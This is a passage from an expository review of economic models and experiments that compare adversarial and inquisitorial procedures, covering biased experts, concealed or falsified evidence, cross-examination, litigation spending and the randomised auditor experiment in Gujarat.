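More evidence reduces both problems. Froeb and colleagues simulated cases with two to a hundred pieces of evidence, and as the number grew, the parties' claims, the bias and the scatter all converged towards what a neutral reading would give. More searching has the opposite effect in the long-tailed pool because it gives each side more to choose from. Here the court sees every piece of evidence, so each new one makes a far-fetched explanation harder to defend. More searching may not solve the problem of selected evidence, but rules that force the parties to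 disclose all their results to each other and to the court could turn it into a problem of interpretation, which more evidence does solve.

The comparison favours the inquisitorial procedure because its neutral expert always finds the best reading, which opposing experts can at most equal. A real court-appointed expert may have a favourite method or make a mistake, and the model does not show how large such errors would have to be before the parties' experts did better.

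### When a second expert makes the first one lazier

A decision maker may be better off hearing from one biased expert than from two, even when the two are opponents. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows this in a model where experts pay to search for verifiable evidence. Each expert searches less when there is another one, whether they are allies or opponents.

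*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012), an earlier version of the argument, contains a model simple enough to work through. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and the regulator permits more use of it the more likely it seems to be harmless. Each percentage point of that probability is worth $10,000 to the manufacturer and costs the rival the same amount. A search that finds evidence with probability *x* costs $150,000 times *x*², and the evidence is correct 80% of the time. For now, hiding evidence costs nothing.

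If only the manufacturer has an expert, the expert searches until it is certain to find something. The regulator expects this, so it lowers its probability of harmlessness to 20% if the manufacturer presents no evidence. When the manufacturer does present evidence, the probability stays at 50% on average. Having evidence is therefore worth $300,000 to the manufacturer, just enough to justify the full search. The regulator learns everything that one search can reveal, and the mean squared gap between its belief and the truth is 0.16, compared with 0.25 if it had no evidence.

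If the rival also has an expert, each expert finds evidence only 62.5% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The regulator's mean squared error rises to 0.18, even though the regulator now hears from two opposed experts with independent errors.

The second expert weakens the first one's incentive to search for evidence by making silence less damaging. When the manufacturer has nothing to show, the regulator suspects it of hiding bad news. A manufacturer with nothing to hide expects the rival's message to correct some of that suspicion, because the rival will often have nothing to show either. Suppose the regulator expects every expert to find evidence 80% of the time. Having evidence is then worth $250,000 to a lone manufacturer but only about $202,000 to one that faces a rival. The manufacturer therefore searches less. The regulator then has less reason to suspect silence, which lowers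 the value of evidence further.

However, the regulator in this example would be better off with both experts if searching cost a fifth less or a twentieth more. Kartik and colleagues' result also relies on the parties' gains rising in proportion to the decision maker's belief, as the manufacturer's do here, and on the decision maker being unable to reward them. By contrast, Dewatripont and Tirole's regulator could raise the advocates' fees enough to make them search.

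### What separates this from the benchmark

In Milgrom and Roberts's benchmark, each party can show whatever the other hides. Xu and Suen point out that many arguments for competition assume, often implicitly, that the parties have access to the same information. In their model, experts draw separate evidence, so the rival usually cannot expose what the manufacturer conceals.

But a second party is not harmful merely because the parties hold separate evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) fixes how likely each party is to have evidence and lets the parties receive independent signals. If neither disclosing nor concealing evidence has a cost, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so the decision maker always gains from the second party. The two results therefore differ because this one assumes that the parties already have their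 information. When information is costly to acquire, opposition can leave the parties with less to disclose.

The cost of submitting evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose the manufacturer must pay lawyers to prepare a test result. A result that would be only just worth the fee without a rival must be better than what the regulator would infer from silence. But the manufacturer expects the rival's message to move the regulator part of the way towards the truth anyway, so it saves the fee and stays silent. With two parties, even lowering the cost can leave the decision maker worse off, although with one party it would help. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* presents this as a qualification to arguments like Shin's for hearing both sides.

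If hiding evidence is expensive, the effect reverses. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries. A firm that risks such a fine hides only results that are clearly worse than what the regulator would infer from silence. It expects another party's evidence to move the regulator towards those results, so it gains less by hiding them and discloses more. A second party then helps the decision maker both by bringing its own evidence and by leading the first party to disclose more.

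This favours penalties for concealment where firms already hold the evidence, as Honda did. Where firms still have to search for it, penalties can make the regulator's judgment less accurate. A party that must reveal everything it finds has no reason to pay for a search, because good and bad news balance out and leave the regulator's belief unchanged on average. In the example with a lone manufacturer, a $100,000 penalty for hiding evidence cuts the chance that its expert finds any from 100% to 50%. The expert still hides all the unfavourable evidence it finds, because the regulator now assumes that a silent expert has most likely found nothing. The regulator's mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.22, which is worse than with two opposed experts and no penalty.

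## When evidence can be faked and money is wasted

The parties discussed so far could hide evidence or keep searching for something better, but whatever they showed was genuine. If they can also falsify evidence, the decision maker has to work out how far each statement is from the truth, and the parties spend money making their statements less accurate, which benefits nobody else.

### Exaggeration that the arbiter expects

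Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (2009), study an arbiter who must set an amount, such as the damages that the manufacturer owes the fishing company. Both parties know the true harm, and each can state any figure. But a false figure needs invented documents or a more compliant expert, so its cost rises with the square of the exaggeration. Testifying also has a fixed cost γ, which even an honest witness pays. With all amounts in units of $10,000, a statement that differs from the truth by *d* costs

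γ + *d*²/2.

Exaggerating by $10,000 therefore costs $5,000 on top of the fixed cost, and exaggerating by $20,000 costs $20,000.

If the arbiter hears only the company, the company overstates the harm by $10,000, because beyond that point another dollar of exaggeration costs more than the dollar it adds to the award. The arbiter expects this and subtracts $10,000, so the award is correct and the company has wasted $5,000. The company cannot save the money by being honest, because the arbiter would subtract $10,000 from an honest figure too. Emons and Fluet point out that the company would exaggerate just as much to an arbiter who believed its figure.

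If the arbiter hears both parties, it awards the average of their figures. Another dollar of exaggeration moves the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates by only $5,000. Each spends $1,250 on distortion, and together they waste half as much as the single witness did. But they pay the fixed cost twice, so hearing both is cheaper than hearing one only if the fixed cost is below $2,500.

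The arbiter can also hear nobody and award the average harm in cases of this kind. Society then loses θσ², where σ² is the variance of the harm and θ measures how much errors matter. If the harm has a standard deviation of $10,000 and θ is 1, this loss is $10,000 on average. The arbiter should then hear both parties if the fixed cost is $2,000, for a total of $6,500, and one party if the fixed cost is $4,000, for a total of $9,000. If the fixed cost is $6,000, the arbiter should hear nobody, because hearing even one party would bring the total to $11,000.

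An arbiter can reduce the waste by sometimes ignoring testimony. Emons and Fluet mention that overworked Italian judges tend not to read all the evidence. Suppose that hearing nobody would cost society $2,000 and that each statement has a fixed cost of $100. Hearing both parties would cost $2,700, which is worse than hearing nobody. But if the arbiter commits to reading the statements only 40% of the time, each party exaggerates by $2,000 instead of $5,000. The total cost falls to $1,800, including the errors in cases where the arbiter reads nothing.

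Exaggeration can even disappear if the parties testify in turn. If the company inflates its figure, the manufacturer can respond by understating its own, and the arbiter blames the company for the disagreement, so the company gains nothing by exaggerating. But it is still an equilibrium for each side to exaggerate by $5,000, and it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest equilibrium instead. The arbiter could also punish both parties whenever their figures differ, but Emons and Fluet leave this out because courts rarely punish perjury.

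### Letting the parties decide whether to speak

Emons and Fluet call this procedure inquisitorial because the arbiter decides who testifies, although the evidence still comes from interested parties. They argue that this is how civil courts in inquisitorial systems mostly work. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009), they compare it with an adversarial procedure in which each party decides whether to testify.

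The two parties then never both testify. If the arbiter can infer the harm from the company's figure, the manufacturer would be paying for testimony that cannot change the award. If the harm is within γ of the average, neither party testifies, because the possible gain is smaller than the fixed cost γ. For example, if the average harm is $50,000 and the fixed cost is $4,000, neither testifies when the harm is between $46,000 and $54,000, and the arbiter awards $50,000. If the harm is $64,000, the company claims about $72,400, and the arbiter infers the true figure. The exaggeration is zero at the edge of the range where neither testifies and approaches $10,000 in extreme cases.

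The table compares the total costs of error and testimony for this example, in which harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000. The social cost of an error rises with the square of its size.

| Social cost of a $10,000 error | Arbiter's best choice if it controls testimony | Total cost of that choice | Total cost if the parties decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Hear nobody | $1,000 | $4,500 |
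| $10,000 | Hear one party | $9,000 | $4,600 |
| $100,000 | Hear one party | $9,000 | $6,100 |
| $500,000 | Hear one party | $9,000 | $12,600 |

If errors hardly matter, the arbiter does best by refusing all testimony, but the parties would still pay to testify in unusual cases. If errors matter a great deal, the arbiter does best by ordering someone to testify in every case, whereas the parties would leave small errors uncorrected. In between, leaving testimony to the parties works better because they testify only when the arbiter's guess would be far off. In this example, their procedure is cheaper when a $10,000 error costs society between about $4,500 and $280,000.

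In general, the error costs at most θγ² when the parties stay silent, and the testimony costs less than γ + ½ when one of them testifies. If θγ² is smaller than γ + ½, the adversarial procedure is cheaper than always hearing one party. If it is larger, the adversarial procedure is cheaper than hearing nobody, because testimony then replaces only errors that would have cost more. Emons and Fluet find no such general rule for comparing the adversarial procedure with hearing both parties. They add that an arbiter who could choose between summoning the parties, refusing to hear them and leaving the choice to them would have the advantages of both procedures.

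These comparisons do not include a neutral investigator. If a $10,000 error costs society $10,000, an honest investigator who could establish the harm for less than $4,600 would be better than either procedure in the table.

The arbiter also has to know exactly how much it costs each party to lie. Suppose the arbiter hears only from the company, and the company has found an expert who charges half as much for each distortion. The company will overstate the harm by $20,000. An arbiter who doesn't know about the expert will still subtract $10,000, so the award will be $10,000 too high.

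### When the decision maker cannot undo the lie

In Emons and Fluet's model, falsifying evidence costs money but does not mislead the arbiter once someone has testified. Vaccari finds that false evidence can mislead a decision maker choosing between two options.

Suppose each chemical has a score that is positive if the chemical deserves wider use and negative if it deserves a ban. The manufacturer and its rival both know the score, and each reports a score to the regulator. The manufacturer gains $4 million if the regulator widens use instead of banning the chemical, and the rival loses the same amount. Misstating the score by *d* points costs a firm $10,000 times *d*², so neither firm would misstate it by more than 20 points, where the cost reaches $4 million.

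In the equilibrium that Vaccari considers plausible, each firm sometimes tells the truth and otherwise chooses a misstatement at random. If the reports point in opposite directions, the regulator follows the more extreme one. When the score is 5, for example, the rival reports either 5 or a number between −5 and −15. When the score is above 10, the rival would have to report less than −10 to outweigh even an honest manufacturer. Such a misstatement, of more than 20 points, would cost more than the rival could gain. Both firms therefore tell the truth about clear cases.

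| Distance of the true score from zero | Chance that the regulator learns the exact score | Chance of a wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 43% |
| 2.5 | 44% | 33% |
| 5 | 75% | 18% |
| 7.5 | 94% | 5% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 0% |

If the scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the regulator rules wrongly 20% of the time. The two firms together spend an average of $1.3 million per chemical on misstatements, a third of what each has at stake.

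Vaccari also finds equilibria in which the firms behave predictably and the regulator never makes a mistake. He rejects them because they depend on strange beliefs. In one, the regulator would ban a chemical even after both firms, including the rival, reported the same positive score.

### How good the investigator has to be

Vaccari confirms Shin's warning about falsification by showing that opposed parties who can misreport at a finite cost always leave the decision maker with some mistakes. An investigator who learns the truth often enough and precisely enough will therefore always leave fewer. Vaccari's model is more favorable to the adversarial procedure than Shin's in one respect, because its parties always know the truth, while Shin's sometimes do not.

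But the proof doesn't show whether a typical investigator is good enough. In the example, suppose an investigator learns the score with probability *q* and the regulator otherwise has to guess. The regulator is then wrong with probability (1 − *q*)/2, which is below 20% only if *q* is above 0.6. The investigator has to be even better if mistakes do more damage in clear cases than in borderline ones, because the firms' mistakes are mostly in borderline cases, while the investigator is equally likely to fail in any case. If the damage from a mistake is proportional to the score's distance from zero, *q* has to be above 0.78.

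The standard is higher still if more cases are clear. If the scores are spread evenly between −20 and 20, the firms tell the truth about half of the chemicals. The investigator then needs a *q* above 0.8 to make fewer mistakes, and above 0.94 to do less damage. Vaccari's comparison also leaves out the investigator's salary and the possibility of bribery.

A judge can receive genuine evidence even when the experts' reports contradict each other. *Dueling Experts Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification* models partisan experts who show genuine evidence when it helps their side and fabricate evidence when it does not. Their reports therefore always conflict, but one of them always gives the judge the genuine evidence that is available. The judge still sometimes mistakes genuine evidence for fake, or fake evidence for genuine.

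### What the parties spend to win

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that adversarial procedures waste money even when courts reach the right decision, because the parties duplicate each other's work and the side in the wrong pays to mislead the court. Emons and Fluet's first model qualifies this argument, because two witnesses spend less on distortion than one does, although they pay the fixed cost twice.

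*Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) models the waste as a contest in which each party's share of the disputed sum equals its share of the total spending. If the company and the manufacturer dispute $1 million, each does best to spend $250,000. Together they spend half of the disputed sum on litigation, and they split the $1 million equally, as they would have if each had spent only $1,000. *N* rival claimants together spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of the disputed sum, so five people who claim the same $1 million would spend $800,000 in total.

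A judge who investigates reduces this spending. If the judge's own findings decide half of the award, the company and the manufacturer compete only over the other half and spend $250,000 in total. A judge who leads the inquiry can also tell the parties early which facts matter, so they don't spend money proving the others.

However, the judge's inquiry costs money too, and what the parties find may help the court reach the right decision. Parisi concludes that the best procedure is usually a mixture, which should rely more on the judge when there are many rival claimants, when litigation is expensive for the parties or when the court is good at investigating. Posner defended the adversarial procedure against Tullock in 1988, arguing that the people who bear the costs and receive the benefits of a lawsuit should control it, and that giving judges more power would enlarge the public sector.

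Parisi's contest probably overstates the waste, because its outcome depends only on spending and not on the facts. If a dollar spent by the side in the right counts for three dollars spent by the other, the parties spend $375,000 in total, and the side in the right gets 75% of the disputed sum. If its dollar counts for nine, they spend only $180,000, and it gets 90%. Tullock's objection is strongest where courts have trouble telling good evidence from bad, because the parties have less reason to try to mislead a court that can tell the difference.

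A party may also spend too little. The cost advantage that Demougin and Deffains find for the adversarial procedure can disappear when the parties' wealth limits what they spend on evidence. If the company in Parisi's contest can afford only $50,000, the manufacturer's best response is to spend about $174,000. Total spending then falls from $500,000 to $224,000, but only because the parties have unequal means, and the company receives 22% of the disputed sum instead of half.

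### Cross-examination as a remedy

The decision maker would gain if lies cost more. In the example with the scores, quadrupling the cost of every misstatement would halve the range in which the firms lie, from 10 points on either side of zero to 5. Lawyers in the common-law tradition often expect cross-examination, in which one party's lawyer questions the other's witnesses, to expose dishonest testimony. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he also warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false.

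*Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) tests this remedy in a model where parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so the model bears only indirectly on fabricated evidence. The questioner tries to show that a witness is hiding something, and the model shows what can go wrong when the questioner wants to win.

In the main example, a patient sues over harm after a medical treatment. Bad care always causes this harm. Good care causes it only in the 2.5% of patients who have a certain pre-existing condition. Since 5% of patients receive bad care, a court that knows only that harm occurred puts the probability of bad care at 68%. Half of patients have an old medical record that shows whether they have the condition. A patient whose record shows the condition will hide the record, because it suggests that the care was good. If the record exists, the defendant finds it 70% of the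 time.

Without cross-examination, the patient wins unless the defendant produces a damaging record. Patients win 88% of these cases, and about 21% of rulings are wrong.

Suppose the defendant's lawyer can now question patients who have shown no record. One line of questioning exposes every patient who is hiding a record but also makes 26% of those without one look dishonest. When a patient looks dishonest, the court considers good and bad care equally likely and rules for the defendant. Patients then win only 70% of cases, but the share of wrong rulings stays the same because the questioning replaces some wrong rulings for patients with an equal number of wrong rulings for defendants.

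The defendant then stops searching for records, because questioning exposes everyone who hides one. The court knows this, so it becomes more suspicious of patients who show no record. The defendant's lawyer can therefore use much cruder questioning, which 92% of patients without a record fail. In the resulting equilibrium, patients win only 37% of cases and 33% of rulings are wrong. Cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse because it replaces a search for real evidence.

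One safeguard is re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) find that cross-examination and re-examination together reduce errors for any given amount of evidence the questioned party has gathered. But that party still has less reason to look for evidence, since it may lose even after an honest report, so the overall effect can be good or bad.

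The stakes appear modest in the 2021 version's numerical examples. A court that saw all the evidence directly would be right 80% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a court that relies on witnesses who are not questioned. Cross-examination alone lowers the latter figure to between 70.2% and 72.1%. Adding re-examination brings it to between 73.3% and 74.4%, depending on how well the questions can expose concealment without making honest witnesses look dishonest.

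If the two lawyers and the judge are equally skilled, cross-examination followed by re-examination reveals as much as neutral questioning by the judge. If the witness's lawyer is less skilled, Fluet and Lanzi expect the result to fall between that of neutral questioning and that of cross-examination alone. A party that cannot afford a good lawyer may then do better if the judge asks the questions.

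## What courts, audits and laboratory trials show

The models in the previous sections all make assumptions about people, for example that a party searches harder when it has more to win, or that a neutral investigator has no leaning. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions, mostly one at a time and often with students. Some of the most useful evidence comes from studies of what experts and auditors report when different people choose and pay them.

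### A judge who expects guilt

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind published an experiment on whether hearing two sides stops a judge from deciding too early. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether a man who had responded to an assault with force during a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. Each judge heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 pointing each way. In the adversarial version, one student read the damaging statements and another, at a separate table, read the favourable ones. In the other version, a single student read all 50, still in two groups. The experimenters had led half the judges to expect that the defendant was guilty.

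Among judges who expected guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty when a single student read out the statements. This difference was largest halfway through, when judges in the single-student version had heard only the damaging statements. Judges who did not expect guilt decided much the same way in both versions.

The result resembles Froeb and Kobayashi's prediction that competition between the parties can overcome a jury's prejudice. But in their model, this happens because the parties produce more evidence when the jury starts out against them. In this experiment every judge heard the same 50 statements, so the effect came from dividing the statements between two speakers. The economic models cannot produce this effect, because their decision makers respond only to what they hear and who gains from it.

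Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepts these findings but argues that they are weak evidence of which procedure finds the truth. The judges only listened in both versions, whereas an essential feature of an inquisitorial procedure is that the judge asks the questions. The experimenters also presented every statement as true, so the judges heard something closer to closing arguments than to evidence. The case had no right answer, so the judges who followed their prejudice may have been correct. Damaska concludes only that in close cases, a summary by two people counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summary by one.

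He proposed a better experiment, in which researchers would film a staged crime, show the film to witnesses, and have either a judge or two opposing lawyers question them. The researchers could then compare the judge's findings with the film. He expected problems under both procedures. A judge who asks the questions has to read the file first. In doing so, the judge forms a theory of the case and may then listen more closely to answers that fit it. Lawyers who prepare their own witnesses may lead them to fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyers hope to hear.

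Two later experiments support his worry about lawyers. Students watched a film of a fight, talked to a partisan or neutral lawyer, and testified a week after the film. Those who had talked to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. These lawyers changed the evidence while collecting it, whereas in most models a party finds evidence and then shows or hides it.

### Searching when the facts run the wrong way

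Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar case by buying facts from the experimenter with points, which the students believed they could partly turn into money. The price of a fact rose as a student bought more. Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning for a client. The others were neutral students, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the result. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

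| Share of facts favourable to the student's side | Facts bought by a partisan who faced a partisan | Facts bought by a neutral student who faced a neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

The favoured side was an arbitrary label for the neutral students. Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts were unfavourable to their side. Otherwise the difference was too small to be reliable. The experiment therefore only partly supports what defenders of the adversarial procedure often argue, that it brings out more of the facts because each side has a reason to look for them.

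Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the same proportions as they had found them. When the facts were evenly balanced, two opposing partisans gave the judge a balanced picture because each presented the facts the other left out. But when 25% of the facts favoured one side, those facts made up about 36% of what the two partisans presented.

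By a rough calculation, this slant came from unequal searching, and concealment alone would not have produced it. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, of which about seven were favourable, while the opponent bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each showed only the favourable ones, the weaker side would supply seven of the 20 facts shown, or 35%. Had both bought the same number and still hidden the unfavourable ones, it would have supplied 25%.

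In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, a naive jury that starts without prejudice arrives at the true figure because both parties take the same number of samples. The law students did not search equally, so a jury that took their evidence at face value would have underestimated the stronger case. The comparison is inexact because samples in the model have a constant price.

Lind and colleagues point out that the slant can be useful. A search may by chance turn up evidence that is more one-sided than the full facts, and extra work by the losing side then makes the evidence more balanced. If the evidence was already representative, the same work makes a strong case look weaker than it is. They suggest that this suits a legal system that requires overwhelming proof before ruling against anyone.

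The researchers also looked at pairs of one partisan and one neutral student, roughly as in a German criminal trial, where the defence lawyer serves the client but the prosecutor is less partisan than an American one. These pairs always slanted the evidence towards the partisan. A balanced set of facts became 60% favourable to the partisan's client, and a set already 75% favourable became 88%. The neutral student presented facts for both sides, and the partisan then added more for one. A regulator who sends an honest investigator but also hears from the manufacturer could face the same problem if nobody argues against the manufacturer.

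In most conditions, the neutral students bought about as many facts as the partisans, even though they lost points for each one. They also had no reward tied to the decision, which Dewatripont and Tirole argue investigators need. People may therefore search for evidence on both sides simply because it is their task, at least when the work is light and brief.

The number of different facts that reached the judge was also similar under every procedure, between 18 and 20 on average. However, each average comes from only five to ten pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The students worked in separate cubicles, often without a real opponent, and the researchers paired many of them afterwards, so the experiment could not show how lawyers respond to what the other side finds.

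### Finding what one side hides

Economists returned to these questions around 2000 with experiments that gave participants something specific to hide. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) set up disputes in which one party deserved to lose and knew a fact that would prove it. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment's two versions in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the entire inquiry and a referee said nothing until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

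Which procedure worked better depended on what the deserving party knew. If only the undeserving party knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and led to more accurate decisions. If the deserving party had a clue about what the other was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

Both results fit the reasoning behind Milgrom and Roberts's benchmark, in which each party can expose whatever the other hides. In the experiment, an opponent with only a clue could do this, but an opponent without one was less useful than a referee who could question both parties. In the chemical case, a rival that makes a similar product may know which test the manufacturer would rather not discuss. People who fish downstream probably don't, and an official who asks about everything may serve them better.

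Block and Parker analysed the disputes from this experiment in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's model favours the adversarial procedure in such cases if one party is better informed, but according to Guerra and colleagues, the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate. The decision makers did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin assumes, so the result is evidence against his assumption about how people reason, but not against his logic. Researchers could next tell decision makers in advance which party loses if the decisive fact does not come out, and test whether the adversarial procedure then does better.

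Decision makers in the adversarial procedure tended to divide the stake equally, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that this procedure favours moderate outcomes and the inquisitorial one favours extremes. Their explanation is that advocates hide evidence that would justify a change, but the result does not test this. Decision makers who heard nothing decisive could also have split the stake out of ordinary caution.

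Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether competition makes experts more honest. In their experiment, two competing experts told the truth often enough that participants acting as jurors made better decisions. This fits Vaccari's model, in which opposed parties can lie but lose something by lying, and tell the truth much of the time.

#### Spending, settling and taking care

Guerra and colleagues ran an experiment on how the procedure affects what people do before and during a lawsuit, a question that earlier experiments left out. A potential defendant first chooses whether to take care. If harm occurs, the two sides can settle or go to court, where the side that spends more wins. The judge's own inquiry gives a head start to the side in the right, which is the defendant if the defendant took care and the plaintiff otherwise. A larger head start represents a more inquisitorial procedure.

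If damages are $100,000 and the head start is $20,000, the model predicts that the parties spend $80,000 in total and that the side in the right wins 52% of the time. With a head start of $80,000, they spend $20,000 and that side wins 82% of the time. The parties also have less reason to settle in the second case, because the range of settlements both would accept is as wide as what they would otherwise spend in court, so it shrinks from $80,000 to $20,000.

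The participants mostly behaved as predicted. In the more inquisitorial version they spent less in court and settled less often, and careful defendants won more often. Potential defendants also took more care, although this effect was not always statistically significant. The lower spending supports Parisi's argument that a judge who investigates reduces waste. However, the experiment always gave the head start to the side that deserved to win, so it can show how people respond to a judge whose inquiry favours the truth, but not how often a real judge's inquiry does so. It also leaves out the cost of the judge's inquiry.

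#### Predictions that these experiments leave open

None of these experiments tests Dewatripont and Tirole's central claim, that a single investigator whose pay depends on the decision costs more than two advocates. A test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could hire some people to search for evidence on one side and others to search on both, pay everyone according to the decision alone, and raise the fees until people searched. They could also observe whether someone who finds proof for one side stops without looking for proof for the other.

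Testing Daughety and Reinganum's finding that unequal sampling costs bias awards would require an experiment in which parties can secretly discard results. Costs differed in the laboratory experiment by Brocas and colleagues, but all the evidence became public. The comparison by Kobayashi and Froeb also remains untested. An experimenter could test it by varying how often extreme errors occur, and would know the true answer from the start.

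### Experts who know which side hired them

Almost every theoretical comparison assumes that the investigator in the inquisitorial procedure is unbiased, but real experts are often biased. In a 2002 survey that Kim (2016) cites in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, American judges said the most serious problem with expert evidence was experts who abandon objectivity and become advocates for their side.

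Lawyers choose experts who already agree with them, so such complaints do not show that working for a side makes an expert favor it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ruled out this explanation by assigning each expert to a side themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders, and the experts agreed to do some paid consulting in return.

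In the experiment, 108 experts scored the same four offenders from real case files, using two common tests of the risk of reoffending. The researchers led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time.

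The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap was much larger on the test that leaves more to the expert's judgment. This fits Froeb and colleagues' model of competing experts, in which the two sides' claims move further apart when it is harder to tell which reading of the evidence is better. But the experts in that model exaggerate to win, whereas here there was no trial, so nobody's fee depended on a verdict.

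A 2013 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, suggests that most of these experts were probably biased without knowing it, although some may have been trying to please the client. In Vaccari's model, and in Emons and Fluet's, a decision maker benefits when lying becomes harder or riskier. But an expert who believes a slanted score is not knowingly lying, so heavier penalties for perjury would not make the score more accurate.

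Assigning people a side can quickly bias their judgment. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2019), Spamann randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a legal question in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned substantially towards their own side. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that predicting requires a more neutral view than arguing. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts the beliefs and judgments of lawyers and others in the legal system, and how they interpret evidence.

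Opposing experts' biases might cancel out, as they do in the fishing company's and the manufacturer's estimates when their costs are equal. Murrie and colleagues compared the two sides with each other, which shows how far apart the experts were but not whether both had moved equally far from a neutral score. The average of the two could still differ from that neutral score. If only the prosecution can afford an expert, nothing offsets that expert's bias.

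### Who chooses, pays and checks

The blog post distinguishes between an expert who says what the client wants, one who unconsciously becomes loyal to the client's team, and one who sincerely holds an unusual opinion that happens to suit the client. Changing who pays the expert or checking the expert's work may help with the first. The second could stay neutral if nobody revealed who the client was. The third will say the same thing under any contract, so the only remedy is to have someone other than the client choose the expert.

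Kim quotes an example in which 99 out of 100 experts agree on a question. One side can call the outlier and the other side one of the 99. The court then sees one expert on each side, so an almost unanimous field looks evenly split.

Some experts try to stay neutral. Kim mentions A. Bernard Ackerman, a New York skin pathologist who refused to be told which side's lawyer had sent him a case. Hiding the client this way would have prevented the drift that Murrie and colleagues found. But a lawyer could still send the same case to five such specialists and call only the most helpful one, the problem that Daughety and Reinganum analyse.

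#### When a party might choose a neutral expert

Kim finds that a party might choose to hire a neutral expert if it bears the burden of proof. In the earlier two-state example, the manufacturer has a 90% chance of learning the truth, the rival has a 30% chance, and the regulator bans the chemical if nobody proves anything. A partisan expert would hide proof of harm, but that doesn't help the manufacturer, because the regulator bans the chemical either way. The manufacturer wins 45% of all cases whether its expert is neutral or partisan.

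The rival does gain from hiring a partisan expert. A neutral expert working for the rival would sometimes prove the chemical harmless when the manufacturer could not, and the rival would lose 1.5% of all cases this way. Kim finds more generally that a party is more likely to hire a partisan when the circumstances already favour that party.

However, the manufacturer's indifference depends on the regulator suspecting that the expert may be partisan. In the example, if the regulator were sure that the expert was neutral, it would treat silence as evidence that the chemical was harmless rather than as a sign of concealment. It would then allow wider use of the chemical, which would give the manufacturer a reason to hire a partisan. The regulator keeps the burden on the manufacturer only if it thinks there is at least about a 5% chance that the expert is partisan. The argument also assumes that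 experts can hide evidence but can't slant their assessment of it. If they could, a party that bears the burden would certainly prefer an expert who scored the same file more favourably.

#### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

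About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they emitted.

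Under the old system, the auditors were nominally neutral, and their measurements required far less judgment than a risk score does. They still reported what their clients wanted, because a plant could replace an auditor who didn't. Neutrality in Gujarat depended on who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the readings, whereas in models that compare advocates with a neutral investigator, it is a property of the person.

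The repeated measurements also made a better contract possible, because a second measurement gives the regulator a basis for paying for evidence directly. Tirole's case for advocates is weak when a contract can do this. It works for chimney smoke because two competent people should get nearly the same reading. It would be harder to pay an expert for an accurate opinion on a question that no second expert can settle.

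The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once for the same plants, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of these changes. They also did not test an adversarial alternative, such as auditors hired by people living near the plants.

#### Software that only its maker has tested

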